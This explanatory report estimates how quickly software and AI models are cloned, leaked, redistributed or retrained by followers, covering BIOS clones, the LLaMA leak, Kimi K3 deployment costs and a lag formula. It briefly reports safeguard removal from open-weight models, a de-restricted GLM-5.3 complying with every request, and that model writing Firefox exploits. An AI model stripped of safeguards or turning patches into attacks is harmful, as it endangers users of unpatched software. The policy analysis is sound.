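VisiCalc was the first spreadsheet for personal computers. The first copy shipped on 17 October 1979, according to *VisiCalc 1979*. Its makers had no patent on it because American officials rarely granted software patents before a Supreme Court ruling in 1981, as the Computer History Museum's *VisiCalc software* explains. Lotus 1-2-3 copied the basic idea, added charts and simple database functions, and soon outsold VisiCalc. It took three years for a rival to overtake VisiCalc, but less successful imitations appeared sooner.

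The BIOS is a small program that starts a computer and lets other programs use its keyboard, screen and disks. IBM bought most of the other important parts of its personal computer from suppliers that also sold to its competitors, so the BIOS was the main part competitors lacked. IBM had printed the BIOS code in a manual, but copyright law prevented competitors from using it.

Compaq got around this with a clean-room process, which Willison (2026) describes in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation*. One team studied IBM's BIOS and wrote a specification of what it did. A second team wrote a new program from the specification. Compaq announced its computer in November 1982 and began selling it a few months later. In 1984 Phoenix Technologies began selling another clean-room BIOS to any manufacturer that wanted one. One capable company therefore took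 a little over a year to clone the BIOS, while companies that couldn't clone it themselves waited about three years for a ready-made alternative.

Linux has the longest lag in the table, but as with South Africa's nuclear weapons, most of the lag had passed before work began. Linus Torvalds, a Finnish student, started in 1991 and released the first version within months. Much of the delay arose because universities could license Unix cheaply, and so had little need for an alternative, and because ordinary personal computers were too weak to run such a system well until the late 1980s. Torvalds also had help from the GNU project, which had been writing free replacements for other parts of Unix since 1984.

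### Why a clone needs only the behaviour

A program written for the IBM PC calls the BIOS to perform a task, such as reading a particular part of a disk. The BIOS returns data or an error message, but not the instructions that produced it. If Compaq's BIOS returns the same results as IBM's, the program runs on either computer.

*Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers can check a clone by giving it and the original the same inputs and comparing the outputs. When the outputs differ, they change the clone and try again. They can do this without reading the original's code, which helps them avoid breaking copyright law.

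The method works best when a program has a limited set of well-documented functions. Larger programs have many undocumented quirks that other software relies on, and a clone's developers may discover a quirk only when something fails. Wine, which lets Windows programs run on other operating systems, took from 1993 to 2008 to reach version 1.0. Its developers weren't allowed to disassemble Microsoft's code, so when they didn't know how a Windows function behaved, they wrote a small program to test it.

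AI has made cloning commercial software much faster. In October 2026 the developer Brandon Thomas released ArtCraft, a set of free programs that imitate seven Adobe applications. Thomas reportedly built it with the help of Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model released just over two weeks earlier (Guadamuz 2026, *Recreating Adobe*). Mandel and colleagues report that after about two weeks of work, ArtCraft's version of Photoshop, PhotoCraft, displayed 146 of 170 test files correctly. But the project rated PhotoCraft 25–35% ready for daily professional use, and one reviewer called it "only just usable".

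Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used AI to rewrite Next.js, a popular tool for building websites. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare rewrites Next.js as AI rewrites commercial open source*, the new version supports 94% of the functions that Next.js offers to programmers and cost about $1,100 in AI usage. The remaining 6% probably includes some of the hardest cases.

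The AI may also have had more help than Compaq's second team did. Reed Smith's *Clean room coding in the age of AI* describes a similar rewrite of the program chardet and notes that the original was already in the model's training data. Next.js is also open source, so its code was probably in the training data of the model that rewrote it. These projects are good evidence that cloning known software has become cheap, but weaker evidence of how fast AI can clone a program whose code has never been public.

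Developers can also clone a program from its machine code, and AI speeds that up too. Mandel and colleagues compare two projects that rebuilt the source code of video games. A community of enthusiasts took nearly two years to reconstruct a Zelda game from 1998. In 2026, a single developer with many AI agents reproduced 99% of the functions of a Call of Duty game in about three months. The historical cloning lags are therefore probably too long to use in forecasts about ordinary software today.

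### Programs that never leave the vendor

Windows 7 ran on its users' computers, so Microsoft had to give every user a copy. A hosted program runs on the vendor's servers, which send back only the results. Customers can share passwords, but they have no copy of the program to pass on. By 2017, hosted services supplied 22% of the world's software functions, according to an IDC estimate that BSA cites.

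Hosting also lets a vendor withdraw a program. On 22 September 2026 the grill maker Weber shut down the servers for its June smart ovens, which ended remote control and live video. Volunteers have since written a replacement server, but owners must open up the oven to install it.

Competitors can still clone a hosted program, often just by observing what it does. Amazon has never given customers the code for S3, the storage service it launched in 2006, but other companies offer storage software that accepts the same commands. Their programmers could read Amazon's public instructions, send S3 requests and check the replies. Mandel and colleagues note that this reveals what a service does but not how it does it.

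A closed AI model is also a hosted program, but competitors can't clone it command by command, as they can S3, because nobody can write out rules for everything a language model might be asked. A competitor has to train its own model, perhaps partly on the original's answers. Training on those answers, called distillation, is therefore a form of cloning.

Cloning an AI model is easier than cloning a BIOS in one respect, because the clone's answers can differ from the original's as long as they are about as good. Compaq's BIOS had to match IBM's very closely, since a single wrong result from a BIOS can crash a program.

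A company can host a program or an AI model without giving customers the code or weights, but someone may still steal or leak them. The NSA never sold or shared EternalBlue, a tool it had developed for breaking into Windows computers. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017. Four weeks later, on 12 May, attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that spread by itself, locked people's files and demanded payment. Within days WannaCry had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The attackers still had to write the rest of WannaCry, but they didn't have to find the flaw in Windows or work out how to exploit it.

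### Open-source software and open weights

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has compared the company's Llama models to Linux and predicted similar success. People can run and adjust both without the developer's help. But Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) argue in *Open-Access AI* that the comparison is misleading because open weights give outsiders much less than open source code does.

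Programmers can read source code, so if Linux mishandles a file, they can find the lines responsible, see why they fail and correct them. A model's weights are billions of numbers that programmers can't read in this way. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a model that uses the word "delve" too often. People outside the company that trained it can guess that something in the training text caused this, but they can't check without access to the text.

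People with source code can also rebuild the program. Apple based the core of its operating systems partly on open-source code from Berkeley and then developed it separately, which programmers call forking. Someone with only a model's weights can adjust the model but can't repeat the training with different data or a different design. The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open source. In October 2024 it ruled that an open-source AI model must come with its training code and enough information about its data for a skilled person to build something equivalent, a requirement most open-weight models don't meet.

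Linus Torvalds wrote the first version of Linux on a home computer, but most people could not afford to rebuild a leading AI model, even if its developer fully disclosed how it was made. Voss, in *The Model You Cannot Fork*, cites estimates that the final training run for Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $192 million and that the most expensive run will cost about $1 billion by early 2027.

Nobel and colleagues say that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned Llama 2 into a model as good as Llama 3 without the training data. That is probably right, but Meta's decision not to publish its data didn't stop Moonshot and Z.ai from later releasing much stronger open-weight models, using their own data and computing power. A follower with enough money can do without the original data, but a lone programmer usually can't, even though lone programmers can contribute a great deal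 to open-source software.

Running a large model is expensive too. The file for Windows 7 was about 10 gigabytes, and an ordinary computer could run it. GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes, and a typical home computer has only 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of two reduces the total to about 88 gigabytes, but the lower precision may make the model less accurate. Smaller models can run on a laptop. The number of people who can download an open-weight model is therefore a poor guide to how many can use it at its full capability, especially if they want to run many copies at once.

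Open-source projects also improve through outside contributions. Chip makers Intel and AMD both write code that makes Linux work well on their products, and everyone who uses Linux gets it. Contributors can do this because others can usually read a change to one part of a program and test its effects. But a change to an AI model's weights can affect its answers on unrelated subjects, so a developer can't easily combine improvements from hundreds of outside contributors. When the developer releases a new model, people who adjusted the old one generally have to redo their work. Outsiders contribute more to the ordinary software that runs models, because programmers can read and improve it.

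Linux could keep improving even if any one company stopped working on it. Progress in open-weight models depends much more on a few companies that pay for new training runs and publish the models. If those companies stopped publishing, people could still use and adjust the models they already had, but the best open-weight model would fall further behind the best closed one.

These limits matter less for misuse, most of which requires only running a model and removing its safeguards. Nobel and colleagues suggest that open weights may be less dangerous than truly open-source AI because they are harder to build on, but this effect is probably small. They also report that a determined person can remove safeguards for less than $200. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Anthropic in which a version of GLM-5.3 altered to stop it refusing complied with every request.

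## Copying released model weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with a large enough drive can download them within hours. Running the model takes chips, electricity and some skill, so the number of people who have a copy can grow much faster than total use of the model.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights each. On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so there was no central copy for Meta to remove. Other users put copies on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms, according to CFG. Meta sent takedown requests to some sites, but these did not affect copies people had already saved.

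Other people soon adapted the models. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that could run the smallest LLaMA model on an Apple laptop. The program stored each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, which shrank the file from about 13 gigabytes to about 4. Three days later, Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that they had trained further. They soon took Alpaca offline because of safety concerns, but left instructions on a public website for recreating it.

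Outsiders took 17 days to copy, compress and adjust a model that Meta had intended for approved researchers. Meta let almost anyone download the weights of its next model, Llama 2, in July 2023.

### How other companies spread Kimi K3

Moonshot began selling hosted access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. During those 12 days, Moonshot could have cut off any user. Now a user it bans can download the model or buy access from another company.

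Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Moonshot had published K3's weights on 27 July, and both models have 2.8 trillion weights, so K3's first months are a good guide to what will happen to K3.1 Pro.

Google Cloud supported K3 from the first day, with instructions for running it on Google's computers. On 14 August Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, released *Kimi-K3-NVFP4* (2026), a copy of the model in a number format that suits its chips. Its competitor AMD made *Kimi-K3-Quark-MXFP4-AttnFP8* for its own chips. When the K3.1 Pro weights came out, Huawei announced that two of its systems could run them, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A customer who can't get American chips may therefore still be able to use the model.

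Some of the necessary skill spread along with the weights. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Moonshot published part of the software it uses to run K3, including tools for running AI agents at scale. The developers of vLLM, a free program for running language models, rate K3 as hard to set up, but their instructions include complete commands ready to paste in. Anyone who wants to run K3 can therefore skip much of the work that Rethink Priorities estimated at three months for BLOOM.

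Moonshot attaches a licence to its models. The licence for an earlier model, K2, required companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name in their products (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Large companies have reason to obey such terms because Moonshot could sue them, but anonymous users have much less reason to, as the LLaMA leak showed.

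### How long the download takes

Storing a weight in 4 bits takes half a byte, so 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, or 1,400 gigabytes. The actual K3 file is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison. Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, explains that K3's number format also stores a scaling number for each block of weights. In the standard version of the format, 32 weights share one 8-bit scaling number, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight. The total is then

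2.8 × 10¹² × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.49 × 10¹² bytes,

or 1.49 terabytes. Moonshot probably stored some parts of the model in more bits, which would explain the rest.

A one-gigabit internet connection carries a billion bits per second, so downloading K3 takes at least

1.56 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10⁹ ≈ 12,500 seconds,

or about three and a half hours. A home connection with a tenth of that speed would take about a day and a half. The file fits on a two-terabyte portable drive.

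### How many chips the model needs

To answer quickly, a model has to be held in the fast memory attached to the chips that run it. These chips are called accelerators, and most are graphics processors (GPUs) designed for data centres.

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its weights are divided into groups called experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it uses 16 of its 896 experts, plus two that it always uses, according to Moonshot AI. Only about 104 billion weights, less than 4% of the total, are used for each token. This greatly reduces calculation, but all the experts have to be in memory because the choice of experts changes from one token to the next.

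vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026) estimates that the model needs at least 1,680 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so 12 of them would be just enough. They normally come in machines of eight, however, and vLLM's instructions use two machines, or 16 chips. Eight of the newer B300 chips have more than 2,000 gigabytes between them, so one machine is enough. Eight B200 chips have about 1,500 gigabytes, slightly less than the file itself.

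On 28 November 2026, a B300 rented for $10.85 an hour and a B200 for $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The table applies these prices to three possible setups.

| Setup | Rent per hour | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 B300 chips, about the minimum | $87 | $760,000 |
| 16 B200 chips | $152 | $1.3 million |
| 64 B300 chips | $694 | $6.1 million |

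The last row matters because, according to Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators with fast connections between them. Eight chips can hold the model, but a larger group can lower the cost of each answer by spreading out the model's experts and handling many users' requests together.

Buying the chips is also expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, they cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply. At an assumed price of $50,000 each, eight chips would cost $400,000, about as much as renting them continuously for six months, and the rest of the machine would cost extra. The machine would draw about 14 kilowatts, as much as a dozen American homes use on average and more than an ordinary household socket can supply. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost only $1.40 an hour.

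Outsiders can reduce these requirements by compressing the model further. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores K3's experts in 2.5 bits per weight, which shrinks the model to roughly 900 gigabytes and lets it run on one machine with eight H200s. Another method is to merge similar experts. One user did this to the smaller Kimi K2.6, and the resulting *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%* takes up 422 gigabytes instead of about 555 and can run on four H200s. Heavily compressed copies are somewhat less capable than the original, and this user still recommends the full model to anyone with enough hardware because its answers are better.

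### Having a copy and using it at scale

Someone with $10,000 and a copy of K3 could rent the smallest suitable machine for about 115 hours. The machine can work on dozens of requests at once, so this is enough for a good deal of work, but a leading developer can do far more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At the November rental price, that would pay for about 52,000 such machines running for the whole quarter. They would use about 730 megawatts, roughly the output of a large power station. The comparison is rough because much of Anthropic's spending goes on training and large customers pay less than the listed price. Even so, two organisations can have equally good models and differ by a factor of tens of thousands in how much they can do with them.

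Most people who want to use an open-weight model don't need their own copy. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens that K3.1 Pro reads and $10 per million that it writes (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If we ignore the charge for reading, a customer would have to buy about 2,400 tokens of output every second before an $87-an-hour machine became cheaper. For anyone who buys less, the main reasons to run a private copy are to change the model, keep data secret or avoid supervision.

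Some kinds of misuse, such as producing a few cyberattacks, need very little computing or money. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. *Open-weight models* describes how the model started from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and produced attacks that worked on six Firefox releases after a single click.

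A forecaster should therefore use different lags for different uses. If a few copies are enough to do harm, the lag ends soon after the weights become public. If the use requires thousands of machines, such as running a large AI research programme or automating much of a country's office work, the lag depends mainly on how fast the follower can get chips and power.

### What runs on a home computer

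In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long the best models' performance took to reach consumer hardware. It compared leading models with open-weight models small enough to run on one high-end gaming GPU, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. The small models matched the performance leading models had reached 6 to 12 months earlier.

In one example from Epoch's data, OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 52 on a general index of AI ability. Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 53 just under eight months later. But o1 still did better on a difficult science test, by 75% to 71%, and slightly better in a ranking based on users' preferences. Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

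Epoch AI has not published a newer estimate for consumer hardware, and the 2025 figure may no longer hold. The best open-weight models have become far too large for home computers. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 43 times as many. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the K3.1 Pro file would take 49 of them. Home users have to wait for someone to train and publish a much smaller model that is equally good. The consumer lag therefore depends on companies continuing to make and release small models, as well as on copying.

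### The falling cost of running a model

The cost of using a given level of AI capability has fallen quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that the cost fell by an average of 47% per quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall in a year.

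In January 2025, answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy cost about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did equally well for $0.0004 per question. Costs fell fastest soon after a model first reached a given score, at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate had slowed to 4.7-fold a year. One possible reason is that the first company to reach a score can charge a high price until competitors catch up.

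These figures track the cost of running models, so they don't show that training a model to reproduce an existing one gets 13 times cheaper each year. They also don't mean that running a particular copied model gets cheaper that fast, because much of the fall comes from new models that reach the old score with less computing. Someone who downloaded K3 in July and never replaced it would benefit only from better chips and better software for running the same weights. According to Roodman and Bye, the price of computing has fallen far more slowly than the price of a given level of AI performance.

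Estimates of how fast AI prices fall depend heavily on the method. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used more than 21,000 posted prices and found that a given model's price fell by only about 10% a year. Adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, prices fell by about 52% a year, still far less than the 92% implied by Roodman and Bye's 13-fold fall. One reason for the difference is that Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest model that reached each score, while Zhu's index covers prices across the market.

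Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models often reason at length before answering and their token use grew faster than the price per token fell. Neither result is very precise. When Zhu left out tests whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated yearly price change moved by 0.49 log points, or two-thirds of the original estimate.

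Posted prices may also be below cost. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objected that investors have let AI companies sell at a loss, so some of the fall in prices may be a subsidy. People who rent chips to run their own copies don't get that subsidy. The 13-fold figure is a reasonable guide to how fast the price of a fixed test score falls for customers of the cheapest service, but it probably overstates how fast the cost of difficult work falls for someone running a copied model.

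### Stolen weights

CFG treats theft and open release together because they pose similar problems for governments. But a government that steals a model may keep it secret, so the capability reaches one new actor instead of everyone. If the thief or someone else later posts the weights online, the theft has the same effect as a release.

Thieves also get less help. Nvidia and AMD won't publish a version of a stolen model for their chips, and a reputable cloud company won't knowingly host it. An engineer has to write software to run the model unless the thieves also take the developer's.

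Large files are slightly harder to steal because a developer can limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights and watch for unusual transfers. At 10 megabits per second, a file the size of K3 would take about two weeks to copy, which gives the developer more time to notice. This protection is weaker for smaller models, and it doesn't help if an employee can carry a drive out of the building.

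### Whether developers should release weights

In 2026 more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, signed an open letter supporting open-weight AI. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, sets out the arguments on both sides. One argument for release is that people truly own a model only if they can run it themselves. A company that sells hosted access can change the model, restrict what customers do with it or withdraw it. A customer with the weights can keep using the same version indefinitely and doesn't have to send private data to the developer.

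Releasing weights also increases competition, because any company with enough chips can sell access to the same model. K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that open models threaten closed ones less than they appear to, because the companies with the best closed models are also quickly reducing the cost of any given level of performance. Cheaper closed models weaken the claim that customers need open weights to get low prices, but they don't give customers control over the model.

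The main argument against release is that nobody can then control who uses the model or keep its safeguards in place. Moonshot's models already have considerable cybersecurity skills. Franzen reports that the company's score on an independent index of cybersecurity ability rose from 41% with K3 to 64% with K3.1 Pro in about three months. Anthropic did not sign the letter, and said it supports open-weight models without dangerous capabilities. Alexander points out that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so a policy based on Anthropic's statement might soon exclude the best open-weight models.

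Supporters reply that criminals will get open-weight models anyway and that defenders need them too. This is a fairly strong argument against a ban in one country, since Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. It is a weaker reason for the leading developer to publish a new capability immediately. In the Firefox case, the model turned fixes into attacks before users received the fixes, so giving defenders the same model would not have protected those users unless it also helped deliver updates faster.

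Alexander is neutral about open weights and opposes putting political effort into a ban now. The best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open-weight models, so their developers should have some warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. Alexander also expects AI to make hacking and bioterrorism somewhat worse before it makes them catastrophic, and thinks governments would ban open weights after the first serious attack. Alexander acknowledges the main risk, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that a very large attack may become possible before any small one happens.

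A ban after the first attack would stop new releases, but it would not remove the models already on people's drives, including the one used in the attack. Waiting for an attack before banning releases is therefore reasonable only if the models available by then can do limited damage, or if defences can improve faster than people find new uses for the old weights.

CFG concludes that governments should act before release, because released weights cannot be recalled. It suggests restricting only high-risk models, or releasing them in stages. A developer could, for example, sell hosted access for several months, watch for misuse, and publish the weights only if it found little. Moonshot's 12 days of hosted access were too few to learn much. Laws have often identified high-risk models by the computing used to train them. CFG warns that regulators would have to revise such limits often, because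 later models may reach the same capability with less computing. The restrictions would also have to apply in China to affect the models that people now download most readily for advanced work.

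## Reproducing a training run

A rival as rich as the leader can often match a new model within months by training its own, but a poorer one may have to wait years until training becomes cheap enough.

### Compute, data, methods and staff

Compute is usually the largest expense. Training takes about six calculations per weight for each token of text. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens, so it took about

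6 × 175 × 10⁹ × 300 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ calculations.

This covers only the final training run. Before it, developers train many smaller models to find out which designs and settings work, and some large runs fail. Epoch AI looked at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final runs used a minority of each company's research compute. Followers may need fewer experiments because the leader has already shown what works. MiniMax did devote a larger share to final runs, but Z.ai did not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

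A follower also needs data, which was cheap for models like GPT-3. Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities estimates that producing GPT-3's raw dataset cost about $660,000, and that a typical project spent 31 times as much on compute. Newer models also learn by attempting problems and getting feedback, so their developers need large collections of tasks whose answers a computer can check.

The methods needed to reproduce a training run include the model's design, the mix of data, and the software that divides the work among thousands of chips. Researchers have published many of these methods, but it takes experience to choose good settings and notice early that a run is going wrong. Cottier estimates that the core team for a GPT-3-like model needed at least two years of combined experience with such models.

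Skilled staff can partly make up for a lack of compute, because they get more work out of each chip and waste fewer runs. In 2022, a group with about $2 million for compute could have reproduced GPT-3 only if it had the staff and equipment of the top three to seven AI companies. With about $10 million, it would have needed only about four people with two years of combined experience.

### How others caught up with GPT-3

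OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. By December, DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, but did not announce it until a year later. Anyone who relied on published results would have put DeepMind's lag at 19 months instead of seven.

Meta was the first organisation to deliberately reproduce GPT-3. It released its copy, OPT-175B, in May 2022, about 23 months after GPT-3, and researchers could get the weights on request. EleutherAI, a research collective, also tried to reproduce GPT-3 but had not succeeded when Cottier's study appeared. The table gives the study's estimates of the resources used to produce GPT-3 and OPT-175B.

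| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| 90% range for all compute | $15 million to $130 million | $4 million to $10 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Much of the saving came from better hardware. Meta used Nvidia's A100 chips, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 chips OpenAI had used. Better methods contributed little, since Meta was copying a model of the same size. In March 2022 DeepMind published research implying that a much smaller model, trained on more text, could match GPT-3 with about a third of the compute, but this came too late for Meta to use.

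Cottier found that compute was the main barrier to reproducing a training run, ahead of expertise. As far as the study could tell, every developer that had succeeded by 2022 was an AI company with more than $10 million or a partnership that included one. No university, volunteer group or very small company had done it alone.

This explains EleutherAI's difficulties better than Meta's delay. Meta could easily have spent $49 million in 2020, so it must have waited partly for other reasons. Even DeepMind and Google, which already had the chips and engineers, were slow to see that such a model was worth building. Cottier judges that publicity about GPT-3 sped up its imitators more than anything else, including donated compute and free training software.

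### A formula for the lag

For followers that are short of money, a simple formula gives a rough estimate of the wait. Suppose the leader spends C to reach a capability and the follower can spend only C/B, so that B is the ratio of their budgets. If the cost of reaching that capability falls r-fold each year, it will be C/rᵗ after t years. The follower can afford it when

C/rᵗ = C/B,

which means that rᵗ = B, and therefore

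t = ln B / ln r.

If the leader's budget is ten times the follower's and the cost of reproducing a training run falls threefold a year, the lag is ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1 years. A hundredfold difference in budgets only doubles the lag to 4.2 years, because the cost keeps falling threefold each year.

Cottier's figures give an estimate of r. Total compute cost fell from $49 million to $6 million in 23 months, or 1.92 years, so

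r = (49/6)^(1/1.92) ≈ 3.0.

This value of r is very uncertain. If GPT-3 cost as little as $15 million and OPT-175B as much as $10 million, r would be only 1.2. If GPT-3 cost as much as $130 million and OPT-175B as little as $4 million, r would be about 6. Using this r to predict Meta's 23 months would also be circular, since those 23 months are part of the calculation.

### How fast training gets cheaper

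The cost of training a model to a given level falls for two reasons. Better methods reduce the number of calculations needed, an improvement researchers call algorithmic progress, and better chips reduce the price of each calculation. Most studies measure only algorithmic progress, so their figures suit a comparison of two developers' compute. For a comparison of budgets in dollars, r should be somewhat higher, because it must also include the falling price of compute.

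Several estimates of algorithmic progress are close to Cottier's figure of three, even though his mostly reflects better chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three of them. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about 2.8-fold a year, halving roughly every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025, and a study of open models put it at about threefold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used the length of the tasks that AI models can complete and estimated 3.5-fold, with a 95% range of about 2 to 37.

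Other estimates are far higher. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year across published work. The top of the range comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. It looked at how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls after someone first reaches it. The weighted average over several capability levels was 60-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold. The author expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

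The MIRI analysis measures what a follower cares about, but it relies on benchmark scores, so some of the apparent saving may come from developers tuning small models for the tests or training them on larger models' answers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which reviews the literature, gives only "several times" a year and warns against trusting the exact numbers. The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters.

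| Leader's budget ÷ follower's | Lag if r = 2.5 | r = 3 | r = 4 | r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 months | 12 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 30 months | 25 months | 20 months | 9 months |
| 100 | 60 months | 50 months | 40 months | 18 months |

### What it costs to retrain GPT-2

GPT-2, the model OpenAI released before GPT-3, has the longest record of falling costs because hobbyists keep retraining it. In 2019, OpenAI trained it on 32 of Google's AI chips for a week at $8 an hour per chip, for a total of about $43,000. In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported beating GPT-2's average score on 22 tests after three hours of training on one eight-chip machine, which cost about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

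*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a point in between, Karpathy's own replication in 2024, which cost $672. Gundlach estimates that the price of each calculation had fallen about tenfold by then and that the replication used about a third as many calculations. Together these account for a 30-fold reduction in cost, out of a total reduction of 64-fold. The remaining factor of two presumably came from software that makes fuller use of the chips.

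Algorithmic progress had therefore reduced the calculations only threefold in five years, or about 1.25-fold a year, far below the general estimates. One possible reason is that GPT-2 is small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that save more compute in larger training runs: the switch to the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of text. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so later replications could not gain from the switch.

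*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a model in which new methods help only developers with enough compute to use them. If this is right, a forecast for a follower with a small budget should use a lower r than the published averages, which gives a longer lag.

The cost of reproducing GPT-2 has since fallen faster. It dropped ninefold, from $672 to $73, in two years at most, or at least threefold a year. But hobbyists have been competing to train this kind of model as quickly as possible, and few other models attract as much of this effort.

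### Comparing like with like

The budgets in the formula have to cover the same costs, but published figures often don't. The best-known example is the $5.6 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported as the cost of training V3, the base model for DeepSeek-R1.

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* checks the cost figure from DeepSeek's technical report. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and each trillion took about 180,000 hours of chip time, for a total of 2.66 million hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that cost $5.3 million. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had under-reported its costs, and estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost about another $1 million. DeepSeek later reported that this second step cost $294,000, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

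None of these figures includes experiments, salaries or overheads. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert warns against treating the cost of the final training run as the full cost of a leading model. The Decoder reports that outside estimates for the whole V3 project range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

GPT-3's total compute cost was about four times that of its final run, so a forecaster who compared one company's total with another's final run could make B four times too large. With r at 3, this would add ln 4 / ln 3 years, or about 15 months, to the lag.

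### Secrecy, chips and growing budgets

If the follower is as rich as the leader, B is 1 and the formula gives a lag of zero, but DeepMind still needed seven months. Even a follower that knows exactly what to do has to train the model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that this takes perhaps three months. The leader keeps improving during that time.

The formula also assumes that followers learn about cheaper methods as soon as someone finds them. If the leading companies keep their methods secret, r will be lower for everyone else. Secrecy can also delay when followers start. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its research on GPT-3, nobody else would have discovered such a model for another six months (range 1 to 18 months). But some followers need little published information. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins,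 a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months.

A company may also be unable to get chips that it can afford. American export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can get, and DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. For such a company, B should be the ratio of the compute each side can obtain, which may be much larger than the ratio of their funds.

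Budgets also change while the follower waits. If the follower's compute grows h-fold a year, it can afford the old capability sooner, and the formula becomes

t = ln B / (ln r + ln h).

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. With B = 10 and r = 3, the lag falls from 25 months to 11 if the follower's compute grows at this rate.

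A follower whose compute does not grow does much worse. If the leader's grows 4.1-fold a year, each new capability starts further out of the follower's reach. In one year the follower then covers

ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 4.1) ≈ 0.44

of the leader's yearly progress, or about five months' worth, so it falls another seven months behind every year. An academic laboratory with a fixed set of chips is in roughly this position. It can still reproduce older models, but those models are further and further from the best.

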